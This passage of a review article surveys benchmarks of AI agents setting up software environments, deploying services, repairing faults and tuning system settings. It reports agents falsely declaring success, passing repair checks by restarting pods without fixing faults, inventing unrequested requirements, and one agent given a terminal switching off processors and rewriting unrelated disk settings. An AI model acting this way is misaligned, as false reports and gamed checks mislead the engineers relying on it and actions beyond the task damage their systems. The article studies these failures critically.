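The DeployBench results are more worrying, since a false report there concerns the whole task. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success. Even if all 74 passing runs across the five models had also ended this way, with the agent stopping and reporting success, 45% of such reports would have been wrong. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest of the five, the same calculation gives at least 12 out of 38, or nearly a third. Reports of partial success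 were far more reliable as a warning, since 32 of the 33 runs that ended with one failed.

These agents had usually run some test. Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.3-Codex set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model efficiently. The agent installed the project's own library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The experiment in the AdaLoRA paper trains a real language model. When the verifier ran a short version of it, with 64 examples and three training steps, the run failed immediately because a package that the toy model didn't need was missing.

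An agent can make this mistake without intending to deceive. It has to choose its own test of success, and the easiest test to write is one that uses the parts it has just installed. A better test would start from the command the user wants to run. The engineer can specify that command in advance or run a final test that is hidden from the agent, as both benchmarks do.

### Diagnosis is easier than repair

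A final pass or fail doesn't show where the agent went wrong. *Failure as a Process* (2026) makes this point about Terminal-Bench, which scores only the final state of the machine, so an agent that misread the first error message gets the same zero as one that mistyped the last command.

*Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) introduces EnConda-Bench, which was built to separate these cases. The team planted known errors in READMEs, the instruction files people usually follow to install a project. Because they knew what was wrong, they could check whether an agent had noticed the error, understood it and proposed the right correction.

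The team began with 323 projects whose README instructions worked. Two language models inserted small errors into the READMEs, such as an incorrect package, a bad command, a path to a file that doesn't exist or steps in the wrong order. To check that each error mattered, the team had GPT-4.1-mini write a set-up script from the faulty README and kept the error only if the script failed. They chose a weak model because a strong one might have silently corrected the error. GPT-4.1-mini and people then checked the errors further, and the team recombined them to produce 4,201 READMEs containing 9,471 errors.

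These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, alone and in two harnesses:

| Harness | Identifies the type of error (F1) | Describes the error correctly | Proposes a correct fix | Environment works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 45.1% | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| OpenHands | 60.1 | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| Repo2Run | 60.6 | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of planted errors the agent found with the share of its reported errors that were real. Without the second part, an agent could score well by reporting errors everywhere. GPT-4.1 without a harness came close to doing this. It found 90.6% of the planted errors, but only 33.4% of the errors it reported were real. Planning has no column because Kuang and colleagues don't score it separately. They use the final result to test planning and execution together.

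OpenHands understood more than half of the errors and had the right fix for about a third. The drop between understanding errors and having the right fix was much smaller for Repo2Run, the agent from the first section that restores a snapshot after a failed command. This suggests that the harness can help with repair even when the model stays the same. For both agents, the largest proportional drop came between proposing fixes and producing a working environment.

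Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to turn what they have learned into effective action. They give examples in which an agent names the right command and then leaves it out of its script. But some of the final drop occurs because the READMEs contain 2.25 errors on average, and the agent generally has to fix all of them. If Repo2Run fixes each error 47.3% of the time, it will fix two out of two about 22% of the time, almost exactly its actual success rate. For OpenHands, the same calculation gives 13%, slightly more than the 10.6% it achieved. So the table is good evidence that agents have trouble finding the right fix, and weaker evidence that they then fail to apply it. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better at either step.

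### Missing tools, invented rules and changes that vanish

One of three recurring failures in SetupBench was that agents didn't install all the development tools. A program may run without its test software or a compiler, but the next developer who wants to change it will need them.

Agents also invented requirements. For example, an agent might decide that the project must use an old version of Python, although neither the task nor the documentation requires it, and then spend its time on conflicts that the old version causes. This kind of error is hard to spot from the result alone, because the environment may work but be needlessly awkward to maintain.

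The third failure was that some changes did not last. Many settings on a Linux machine apply only to one session of the shell, the program that accepts typed commands. If an agent installs a compiler in an unusual folder and sets its shell to look there, every test it runs in that session will succeed. But when an engineer opens a new terminal, the machine can't find the compiler, because the setting disappeared with the agent's session. The agent should have written the setting to a file that every new session reads.

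Arora and colleagues also estimate that 38 to 89% of the agents' actions were unnecessary compared with what an efficient person would have done. An unnecessary command takes time, and if it changes the machine, it can create another conflict.

The rules that *BootstrapAgent* (2026) gives its agent seem intended to address these problems. The agent writes its work into scripts, and a verifier runs them in order in a new, almost empty Ubuntu container. A script will therefore fail if it relies on a setting that existed only in the agent's old session. The agent must assume that no compiler or test tool is present and install each one before its first use. Printing Python's version number does not count as a test. The agent also may not install a published package with the same name as the project, because the test would then check that package instead of the project's own code.

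### Fifty steps in a row

Set-up is hard partly because it takes many steps. In DeployBench, models averaged between 15 and 59. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing a 50-step job is 36% (0.98^50).

Agents can repair mistakes, though, which changes the sum a great deal. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and *n* the number of steps. Then

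P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With e = 0.02, r = 0.9 and n = 50, each step leaves a lasting error only 0.2% of the time, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. If the agent repairs only half of its errors, the chance is 61%, the same as if it made half as many errors and repaired none. Repairing 90% of errors therefore improves the chance of success more than halving the error rate does.

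The DeployBench runs fit this picture. Successful runs averaged about six failed commands and unsuccessful runs about thirteen, including commands that the harness stopped waiting for. Failed commands are evidently a normal part of the job. After a failure, agents read the logs or changed the command 53% of the time in successful runs and 36% of the time in unsuccessful ones, where they more often waited or tried the same thing again.

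The formula wrongly assumes that every step carries the same risk and that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next. Zhou and colleagues point out that an early fix can look successful but cause a conflict several steps later. By then the agent may have made a dozen other changes, and the error message will probably refer to the last of them. Undoing only the latest command won't help, so their agent can go back to any earlier snapshot.

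Difficulty is also concentrated in particular projects. All five models in DeployBench failed on 19 of the 51 tasks, whereas independent failures would have produced about 8 such tasks. Each of the 19 combined at least two kinds of problem, such as an outdated library and a missing CUDA toolkit. An average success rate of 98% per step can therefore cover very different projects. If half the projects allow 99.9% per step and the other half 96.1%, the agent completes 95% of the easy projects and 14% of the hard ones, or 54% overall. The simple calculation, which applies 98% to every project, gives 36%.

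*r* also isn't constant during a run. An agent that doesn't understand an error is likely to misunderstand it again on the next attempt. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a SetupBench run in which an agent that was supposed to build Prometheus, a monitoring program, kept cycling between reinstalling the Go language, downloading packages, changing network settings and clearing locks. About 42% of its set-up commands failed. With another fifty steps, it would probably have kept repeating these actions.

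Even the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Grok-4.20 took about 15 steps per task in DeployBench, but those steps contained 115 separate operations because it packed many instructions into each command. The formula gives very different answers for 15 and 115, although the work is the same.

The most serious problem is that an agent can repair only the errors it notices. A missing library usually produces an error message, but a toy test that passes gives the agent no sign that anything is wrong. If the agent then stops, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with AdaLoRA, it has no later chance to discover its mistake.

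## Deploying a service and keeping it running

An environment that works for the agent that built it may not work for anyone else. In the invented case from the first section, the agent started a vLLM server and sent it a question from the same machine. A firewall might still block a colleague connecting from another building, and the agent's test would not have detected this.

A deployed service needs a network address, access tokens, permission to use the cloud account, and enough machines and memory for its busiest hour. Many hosting platforms autoscale, meaning they add and remove machines as traffic changes.

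The platform also has to detect when a copy of the service has failed. In a health check, it sends each copy a small request at regular intervals and stops routing users to any copy that doesn't answer. The check usually shows only that the program responds, so a model that replies with nonsense can pass. Finally, engineers keep the old container image so that they can return to the previous version if the new one fails, which is called a rollback. A rollback is harder if the new version has changed the database, because the old program may not be able to read the new records.

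### From source code to a running service

*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how far agents get towards a running service. Its 224 tasks come from the server side of open-source web applications, in eight programming languages. The agent reads an unfamiliar project and writes a missing piece of it. In 92 of the tasks, it must also configure the environment and write the files that build and start the container. The evaluators then build a separate container from the agent's files, start the service and send it requests from outside. Settings that existed only in the agent's own session don't carry over to this container, and correct code gets no credit if the service doesn't start.

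An agent based on GPT-5 wrote the tasks and their tests. The team kept a task only if its tests passed on the original project and failed after the relevant code was removed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, succeeding in 63.2% of attempts, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 with 50.1% and GPT-5 with 49.4%. On the 92 tasks with configuration, about 78% of Claude's services started, and about 80% of those passed the functional tests. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got fewer than half of their services to start, but more than 80% of the ones that started passed the tests.

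Yang and colleagues conclude that configuration and deployment are the main bottleneck. That is true of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but Claude failed about equally often at both stages. The second percentage also leaves out every project whose service never started. If those were the harder projects, the comparison makes the agents' coding look better than it is.

The harness also mattered a lot. GPT-5 succeeded about half the time in OpenHands but less than 20% of the time in a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher. But ABC-Bench stops once the service has answered its test requests, so it doesn't cover heavy traffic, cloud provider permissions or rollbacks.

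### A confident deployment that could not run

Deploying on a commercial cloud involves more of these complications. In Hugging Face's *Teaching a coding agent to deploy production endpoints on Amazon SageMaker* (2026), an employee describes asking Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, to deploy models on SageMaker, Amazon's model-hosting service.

The first model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small text model that had been public for over a year. The agent chose to serve it with TGI, an older serving engine that Hugging Face has since archived. The available versions of TGI were older than Qwen3's design, so the service failed its health check. The agent tried a newer version of TGI, which also failed. It switched to vLLM after about 80 minutes and four failed deployments, each of which used GPU time. The service then worked, but the agent left a README that recommended TGI.

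The second model, Google's DiffusionGemma, was less than a month old. It handles images as well as text and generates output by diffusion instead of one token at a time. The agent confirmed that the model existed and wrote a deployment script, again using TGI, which cannot run this kind of model. It remarked that TGI "may not have a backend for that", but handed over the script without checking.

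The employee then wrote six skills, the kind of instruction files that AMD also packages for agents. Under one, the agent must look up the container's address in Amazon's current catalogue, never rely on memory for it, and never use TGI by default. Others cover permissions, Python versions, autoscaling and alarms.

With the skills loaded, the agent picked vLLM for Qwen3 before creating anything, and the service was live in about eight minutes. It set up three alarms and autoscaling between one and two machines. It noticed that a token limit had cut short the reply to its test question, and reported this instead of simply counting the test as passed. After the trial, it deleted the service and checked that it was gone.

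The demonstration is vivid but small. Hugging Face says the skills made the agent consistent across every model tried, but shows only the Qwen3 run. For DiffusionGemma, it says only that the relevant skill "would have" steered the agent away from TGI. The Qwen3 result is also unsurprising, because the skills contain the answer to the problem that had just delayed the agent by 80 minutes. The user had not asked for autoscaling or alarms, so faulting the first run for omitting them is a little harsh. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest, since the skill for choosing containers favors the company's own.

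### When the model is newer than the training data

According to the article, agents do worse with newer technology because a language model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date. This is plausible, but two cases can't establish it. DiffusionGemma was unusual as well as new, and the agent might have deployed a month-old model with an ordinary design without trouble.

The Qwen3 failure had a somewhat different cause. The model was old enough to appear in training data, but the agent's idea of how to serve it was out of date. Tutorials had recommended TGI for years and presumably outnumbered the newer advice. So an agent can go wrong with a familiar model if any other layer of the stack has changed. Such mistakes may be harder to anticipate, because neither the user nor the agent has an obvious reason to look anything up.

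The article also says that neither failure was a failure of reasoning, which seems too generous in the case of DiffusionGemma. The agent had already raised the right doubt and had just looked up the model, so it could probably have looked up what TGI supports too. An engineer in the same position would check before writing the script. Either better knowledge or a habit of checking doubtful assumptions would have prevented the mistake.

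Skills go out of date too. During the Qwen3 run, the agent lacked permission to query the list of current containers, so it fell back on a version number stored in the skill. That number was still valid, but someone has to keep updating it, though correcting one file is much quicker than waiting for a new model.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

Site reliability engineers keep a service running once it is live. When something breaks, they detect the fault, locate its cause, repair it and confirm that the service has recovered. Suppose a shop's checkout page starts to fail. An alert goes off, and an engineer traces the errors to a payment program configured with the wrong network port. The engineer corrects the port and then checks that real orders are going through.

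Researchers usually recreate such faults on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers in groups called pods across many machines and restarts containers that crash. Two widely used benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, introduced faults into live Kubernetes applications, but their tests of repair were weak. AIOpsLab accepted a repair if every service was up afterwards, and ITBench if the alert had cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting pods, which cleared the alert without fixing the fault.

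SREGym has 90 problems, 34 of them adapted from those two benchmarks. The new ones include failing disks and several faults at once. The agent submits a written diagnosis, then attempts a repair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the diagnosis with a nine-question checklist, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled answers. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

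Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem. These are the results without added distractions:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Repair after a correct diagnosis | Repair after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
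| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

A correct diagnosis helps an agent repair a fault, but it isn't always enough, and an agent can often repair a fault without one. Claude Code repaired more than half of the faults it had misdiagnosed. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy, such as a restart. At other times it saw that the fault persisted and tried another theory. Stratus, which was built for this work, can undo a failed repair and try again.

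A lucky repair gets a shop back online as well as any other, but a fault that nobody has explained may return. When the researchers made a disk return occasional read errors, both Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk. An engineer who believed them might rewrite sound code while the disk got worse.

Distractions hurt diagnosis more than repair. Adding brief, unrelated disturbances lowered Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis to 62.6%, but its rate of successful repair stayed at about 76%. The agents tended to blame the first abnormality they found, and some then dismissed evidence of the real cause because it didn't fit.

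### The right diagnosis and the wrong remedy

The gap is wider in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which uses 302 incidents recorded in a demonstration shop made up of many small programs. The models read the logs and measurements, named the faulty program and chose a repair. Given retrieved reference material, five Chinese models named the right program in 91.4 to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3%. Even when they had correctly identified both the program and the type of fault, 39.5 to 62.0% of their repairs were invalid.

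A typical mistake is to recognize that one program can't look up another's network address, but still recommend restarting the program. The lookup will fail again after the restart unless someone repairs it.

These figures may overstate the problem, because a repair counts as valid only if it matches a list the researchers prepared for that incident. Even with the correct diagnosis every time, a lookup table from faults to remedies produced a valid repair only 59.9% of the time. The best model did about as well, so either the models add little to a lookup table or matching the list requires details that a diagnosis doesn't supply.

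Qi and colleagues tested one model's choices on the live system. All 146 of its valid repairs restored the service, which is good evidence that the list contains real remedies. But the result doesn't show whether some of the rejected repairs would also have worked. The team also created its faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disturbs a system on purpose. Clark and colleagues object to faults made this way, arguing that the only real cure is to switch the tool off.

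Both studies find that a correct diagnosis does not always lead to a correct repair, but they differ widely on how often it does. In SREGym, Claude Code repaired 84% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly. It could try a fix, look at the result and try again, whereas the models in the second study had to commit to one answer. That could explain most of the difference, so a low score for written recommendations is a poor guide to what an agent can do on a live system.

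### Confirming recovery

A service can recover briefly and fail again at the next restart, so *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether the system works, whether the repair will last and whether the agent has cleaned up. Eighteen combinations of model and harness made three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as recovering a database or removing a crashed node from a cluster. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks for a working system, 80.9% of those for a lasting repair and 38.9% of those for cleanup.

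The last figure comes from only two tasks. One of them recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its registered identity. Many agents restored the data service, but only one attempt in 54 also closed the incident record. Leaving the record open is less serious than an outage, but in a real team it could lead the next engineer to investigate a problem that no longer exists.

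Some agents did damage just by investigating. In the database task, the data the agents had to recover was in a log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying that log could make the database software discard the log, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest of these tests and has the newest models. Its 20 tasks use three realistic applications: a workplace chat service, an online shop and a business management system. Agents had an hour and limited permissions. After an agent finished, the verifier measured the service under traffic for three minutes. It also restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent hadn't damaged data or changed anything off limits.

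The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at one of its higher reasoning settings, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged across settings, Astra passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. For the eight models with five reasoning settings each, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost more than doubled.

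The agents had most of their trouble after they had found the solution. In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials still failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the service had not recovered. For example, a queue might still be draining, or the fault might have left duplicate records that someone had to remove. Nearly all the others failed a safety check, often because the agent had kept adjusting a system it had already fixed.

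An agent can stop too soon or go on too long. Fu and colleagues found that agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19% of the time. Harder tasks explain some of this gap, but the pattern also held in 11 of the 12 tasks where quick and slow finishers could be compared. An agent should keep measuring the service under load and make changes only when it has a new reason to.

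On tasks with several faults, agents also carried out only part of the solution in 595 trials. They passed 15 of these trials but declared the repair complete in 549. The false reports of success seen in the set-up benchmarks evidently persist in newer models and also occur in repair work.

Comparing these scores with human performance would help in judging them. Fu and colleagues cite a comparison from another benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. That result covers only one database system, PostgreSQL, and we can't assume the same gap for the newest agents on other tasks.

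### A stream of faults

All these tests give the agent a single incident. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of an application for 90 minutes and introduced about 60 faults during the first hour. Nobody told the agents when a fault began. Every two minutes, they read the alerts and their own notes and had 110 seconds to act. Each fault lasted between 4 and 12 minutes, and on average about six were active at once.

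For each fault, let *a* be 1 if the agent linked it to the right alerts, *b* be 1 if it found the cause, and *c* be 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. If the agent attempts no forbidden action, its score is

Score = 100 × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3.

The best of the ten methods scored 41.3, almost entirely for linking faults to their alerts and finding causes. It grouped the alerts with fixed rules and called a language model, Kimi K2.5, once per round. The second-best method scored 33.5 using fixed rules and no language model. An agent that only linked every fault to its alerts would score 33. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

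The repair rate of one fault in forty reflects the test conditions and the models used, so it is not a general limit on what agents can repair. Tian and colleagues designed the schedule as a stress test, and human engineers would probably miss many of its deadlines too. They used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were not the strongest models available, on a budget of less than $8 per run. One agent that fully handled none of the faults on the main schedule handled 16.7% when there were only five, although other conditions also differed.

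The more useful part of the design is a comparison run in which nobody intervenes, because it shows whether an agent made things worse. With Kimi K2.5, one method left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than if it had done nothing. Several other methods also did harm, but less.

### Five days at Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2.5, reports a much longer run with its successor, Kimi K2.6. According to the Kimi website, an agent using K2.6 worked autonomously for five days for the team that runs the company's reinforcement-learning systems. It handled monitoring, incident response and system operations, taking problems from alert to resolution. Moonshot supports this with an anonymised work log but does not state how many incidents, errors or human interventions there were.

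A log like this can be evidence that an agent kept going for days, and of which actions it took and in what order. If the log includes the output of the commands, a reader can check whether a repair had the intended effect. The run also lasted five days, far longer than any of the benchmark runs, and was part of a team's actual work.

An agent's log is a poor source on what the agent missed. A fault it never noticed won't be logged as a failure, and a problem may still be marked as resolved even though the repair failed the following week. To find these cases, someone would have to compare the log with independent monitoring and users' complaints.

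A log also can't show what would have happened without the agent. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) makes this criticism of several tools whose reported accuracy comes from live use. Without a comparison run, a reader can't tell whether the agent helped or the incidents were easy. Kubernetes restarts crashed containers automatically, so an agent could record a recovery it didn't cause.

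An agent's perfect record means little unless we know how many incidents it covers. If an agent resolves all of *n* independent incidents, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 45% for five incidents and about 3% for a hundred.

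## Tuning by changing settings

A running service can still be slow or cost more to run than it should. Changing its settings is usually the easiest fix to try because it doesn't require rewriting the program.

In the tuning formula from the first section, the context *c* has three parts: the workload *w*, the hardware *h* and the software version *v*. There are usually limits as well, so the tuner has to choose settings *x* that maximise the performance

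f(x, w, h, v)

subject to

latency(x, w, h, v) ≤ L, memory(x, w, h, v) ≤ M, and correct results.

The limits matter because it is easy to gain speed by making something else worse. Lustre, the file system that STELLAR tunes, has settings that switch off checksums, the numbers it uses to detect corrupted data. Switching them off makes Lustre faster, so it would look like an improvement on a benchmark that measures only speed.

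### Why the search is hard

Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026) report in *TuxBot* that Linux alone has more than 1,200 adjustable settings. They gave MLOS, a tuning framework that uses Bayesian optimisation, a few dozen trials on three database workloads. MLOS improved performance by an average of 119% when it controlled 4 settings and by 13% when it controlled 41. The best choice of 41 settings is at least as good as the best choice of 4, because a tuner could leave the other 37 at their defaults, but it is harder to find among so many more combinations.

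Settings also interact. *Auriga* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform for businesses. One setting limits the number of transactions in a block, and another limits the block's size in bytes. With limits of 1,500 transactions and 8 MB, a block reaches the byte limit first whenever its transactions average more than about 5 kilobytes. Raising the transaction limit then has no effect, so a tuner that changes one setting at a time may conclude that the transaction limit doesn't matter.

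Trials can be slow. To test one configuration of Fabric, a tuner has to update every node and restart the whole network. Readings also vary from run to run, so a tuner can mistake a lucky run for a better configuration. Some configurations also perform very badly. *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026) cites a case in which the worst configuration of Storm, a stream-processing system, ran 480 times slower than the best.

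### STELLAR, step by step

STELLAR deals with most of these difficulties by shrinking the search before it starts. It splits the Lustre manual, which has more than 600 pages, into short passages and stores them in a searchable index. For each setting it can change, it retrieves the 20 most relevant passages, and GPT-4o uses them to write a description and a permitted range. Some ranges are formulas. For example, the read-ahead limit for one file can be at most half the overall read-ahead limit, which can be at most half the machine's memory.

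STELLAR drops any setting that the manual doesn't explain well enough, on the assumption that undocumented settings matter less. This is not always true. It also drops on/off settings such as checksums, because these usually involve a trade-off that the user should decide. GPT-4o then picks the settings likely to have a large effect on speed, which leaves 13.

Next, STELLAR runs the user's program with the default settings while the tool Darshan records how the program reads and writes files. An analysis agent writes and runs code to summarise this record. A tuning agent reads the summary and can ask for more analysis, test a configuration or stop.

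Egersdoerfer and colleagues describe a run on a benchmark in which 50 processes create, read and delete a total of 200,000 files of 8 KB each. The tuning agent asked for more detail on file sizes and on how many operations dealt with metadata (such as opening or deleting a file) rather than file contents. It concluded that metadata operations dominated and proposed a configuration, with a written reason for each value. The benchmark ran 1.58 times as fast when STELLAR repeated it with these settings. The agent pushed the settings further in the same direction for two more rounds, gained little and stopped.

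Finally, the agent turns what it learned into rules. Each rule names a setting, gives general advice and describes the kind of workload in which the advice worked. The agent leaves out the program's name so that the rule can apply to other programs. If a new rule contradicts an old one for the same kind of workload, STELLAR deletes both. If they differ only slightly, it keeps both as alternatives to test next time.

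Two of these steps were essential, at least on the small-file benchmark. When the team removed the descriptions taken from the manual, the agent barely improved on the defaults. It wrongly treated a stripe count of −1 as a way to spread files more evenly over the storage servers. The stripe count controls how many servers share each file, and −1 splits every file among all of them, which is wasteful for an 8 KB file. When the team instead removed the workload analysis, the agent increased the read-ahead and transfer sizes, which suits large files.

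### How good the settings were

STELLAR's largest gain was 7.8 times the default speed, but Lustre's defaults are a weak baseline because they have to be tolerable for every kind of program. A human expert's settings are a more informative comparison. The expert received a full description of each benchmark and its Darshan record, and had practically unlimited time to suggest settings. STELLAR, limited to five attempts, did about as well on most of the five benchmarks. It did better on IO500, which mixes several kinds of work, and slightly worse on a test with 2 KB files.

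But the comparison used only one expert, and it was uneven. STELLAR tested each configuration in its run and was scored on the best one. Egersdoerfer and colleagues don't mention letting the expert test anything. An expert who could also try five configurations might well have won more often.

The stored rules helped too. When STELLAR used them to tune the same five benchmarks again, its first guess was much better on four of them, and it caught up with the expert on the 2 KB files. Rules learned from the benchmarks also made tuning steadier on three workloads that were new to STELLAR and modelled on scientific applications. The result on new workloads is stronger evidence that the rules are useful, since a rule learned from a benchmark could easily have applied only to that benchmark.

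### One tuner for several storage systems

STELLAR tunes only Lustre. *StorageXTuner* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents so that the same tuner can handle different storage systems. The Executor runs a benchmark in a container with fixed processor and memory limits. The Extractor writes a small program to get the measurements from the logs, whose format varies between systems and versions. The Searcher proposes several new configurations, compares their results and picks one to develop further, but can return to another later. The Reflector keeps a list of lessons, such as "a larger write buffer raises throughput".

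A lesson starts with a provisional confidence score. The Reflector raises the score when later benchmark results support the lesson and lowers it when they don't. Only lessons that keep succeeding go into long-term memory. This is more cautious than STELLAR, which can store a rule after a single tuning run.

With GPT-4o, StorageXTuner raised the throughput of RocksDB, a database engine, by up to 575% over its defaults and by up to 111% over ELMo-Tune, an earlier tuner based on a language model. On CacheLib, Meta's caching software, the gain over the defaults was at most 26%. On MySQL, StorageXTuner increased transactions per second by up to 709% on a standard test called TPC-C, and it beat a Bayesian tuner and a reinforcement-learning tuner.

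The 709% gain mostly reflects how poor the default settings were for this test. StorageXTuner beat a single, unassisted suggestion from the language model by only 29%. If both percentages refer to the same run, asking the model once made MySQL about 6.3 times as fast as it was with the defaults, and StorageXTuner's agents, benchmarks and stored lessons raised that to 8.1 times.

The agents made a clearer difference to reliability. On RocksDB, a model given only a general description of the task produced invalid configurations 56% of the time. Typical errors were misspelled options, options from the wrong version, confused units and memory settings that exceeded the budget. Adding information about the workload and hardware cut the rate to 38%, and adding the search method and stored lessons cut it to 10%. Automatic checks removed the remaining errors but did not make the final configuration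 faster.

### The load at which throughput collapses

A tuner can search well and still pick the wrong configuration if it measures performance badly. Suppose one configuration of a service handles up to 600 transactions per second and another handles up to 900. If the tuner sends 500 per second, both will complete about 500 and look equally good. The tuner has to send more than 600 per second to tell them apart.

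Auriga, from Zhang and colleagues, does this for Fabric. After one agent proposes a configuration, a second agent called the Send-rate Prober deploys it and sends transactions at a low rate. It raises the rate in large steps until throughput collapses, then goes back and takes smaller steps to find the peak. A third agent records the changes in settings and throughput, with a possible explanation. The agent that proposes configurations can ask to stop, but the harness allows this only after checking that the search has been thorough enough. This precaution is sensible because agents often declared success too early in the set-up and repair benchmarks.

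Auriga's headline result is 1,226 successful transactions per second, 6.0 times the 205 of default Fabric. This gain doesn't come from settings alone, because Auriga also uses a separate scheduler that keeps conflicting transactions apart. In the same comparison, Athena, an older reinforcement-learning tuner, reached 612 without such a scheduler.

The team also tested the settings alone, on a workload without conflicts. Every tuner had 50 rounds. Auriga took about 3.9 hours to complete them on a network of 8 peers (the machines that keep copies of the ledger). BCTuner, which also uses a language model but tests every configuration at a fixed rate, was the second-best tuner on three of the five network sizes. Auriga beat it by 6 to 21% on those three. With 40 peers, Auriga reached 316 transactions per second, 73% more than Athena and 77% more than BCTuner.

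Zhang and colleagues blame BCTuner's poor result with 40 peers on its fixed transaction rate. A larger network can handle fewer transactions per second, so the fixed rate overloaded configurations that would have done well at a lower rate. If they are right, much of Auriga's lead comes from better measurement, and a statistical tuner could use the same probing method. Auriga also runs several load tests in each round, so the rounds weren't equal.

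The best settings depended heavily on the size of the network. Auriga set the maximum number of transactions in a block 25 times higher for 8 peers than for 40. Settings tuned on a small test network would therefore be far from the best ones for a large network.

### On a copy or on the live system

STELLAR, StorageXTuner and Auriga all tune offline, on a test system, where a bad trial only wastes time. The tester can also make trials comparable by resetting the system between them. The STELLAR team deleted all the data files, cleared the caches and remounted the file system between tuning runs, which nobody could do to a system in use.

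Offline tuning is risky because the copy may differ from the real system. StorageXTuner's MySQL test used a 1 GB database, generally on a machine limited to 4 GB of memory. By default, MySQL sets aside 128 MB for cached data, so it can cache only about an eighth of that database. A tuner can raise the limit until the whole database fits in memory, which probably explains much of the gain. A 500 GB database would not fit in the same machine's memory.

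Online tuning avoids the mismatch by changing the settings of the running service and watching what happens, but users experience every bad trial. Liargkovas and colleagues show this with MLOS and Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. The p99 latency, the time within which the service answers 99% of requests, rose from 1.43 milliseconds after 10 seconds of tuning to 64 milliseconds after 20. MLOS had combined settings that were each within their permitted range but together were unsuitable for a service that has to respond quickly. The service recovered, but MLOS later set the processor's minimum speed above its maximum, and latency rose again. Throughput stayed within about 15% of its target the whole time, so an operator who watched only throughput could have missed the worst delays.

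Removing a bad setting may not undo the damage either. If requests arrive faster than a service can answer them, a queue builds up, and the service may stay slow after the old setting returns while it works through the queue. This happened to the search engine Xapian. Under MLOS, its p99 latency reached about 80 seconds, compared with 49 milliseconds under the default settings, and didn't recover before the session ended.

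### TuxBot

TuxBot, from the same team, uses language models to tune Linux while a program runs. Every few seconds, a small, fast model reads the current measurements and recent history and proposes a change. Every few tens of seconds, a slower model reviews a longer period and revises the strategy. Together, the two models perform nearly as well as the slower model making every decision, at roughly half the cost, about $0.20 per session.

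TuxBot's models can only request new values for an approved list of settings, not run commands, and a validator rejects anything outside the list or the permitted values. The team chose this design because an agent they had given a terminal switched off processors and rewrote disk settings that had nothing to do with the task. The validator can't detect every bad combination of permitted values, so TuxBot still depends on the model's judgement.

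On 13 workloads, TuxBot improved performance by an average of 72.5% over the Linux defaults. The paper also claims a lead of 153.3% over MLOS, the best of its rivals. These are the p99 latencies, in milliseconds, for six of the workloads after the tuning phase; lower is better:

| Workload | Defaults | TuxBot | MLOS | Simple Bayesian tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masstree | 23.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
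| Silo | 22.6 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| TPC-C | 77.7 | 66.1 | 80.9 | 95.6 |
| Wikipedia | 41.7 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| Memcached | 1.4 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| Xapian | 49.1 | 38.6 | 80,621 | 70,549 |

The 72.5% average comes mostly from Masstree and Silo, two data stores for which the Linux defaults were so poor that every tuner in the table made them much faster. On the other 11 workloads, TuxBot's average gain is about 10%.

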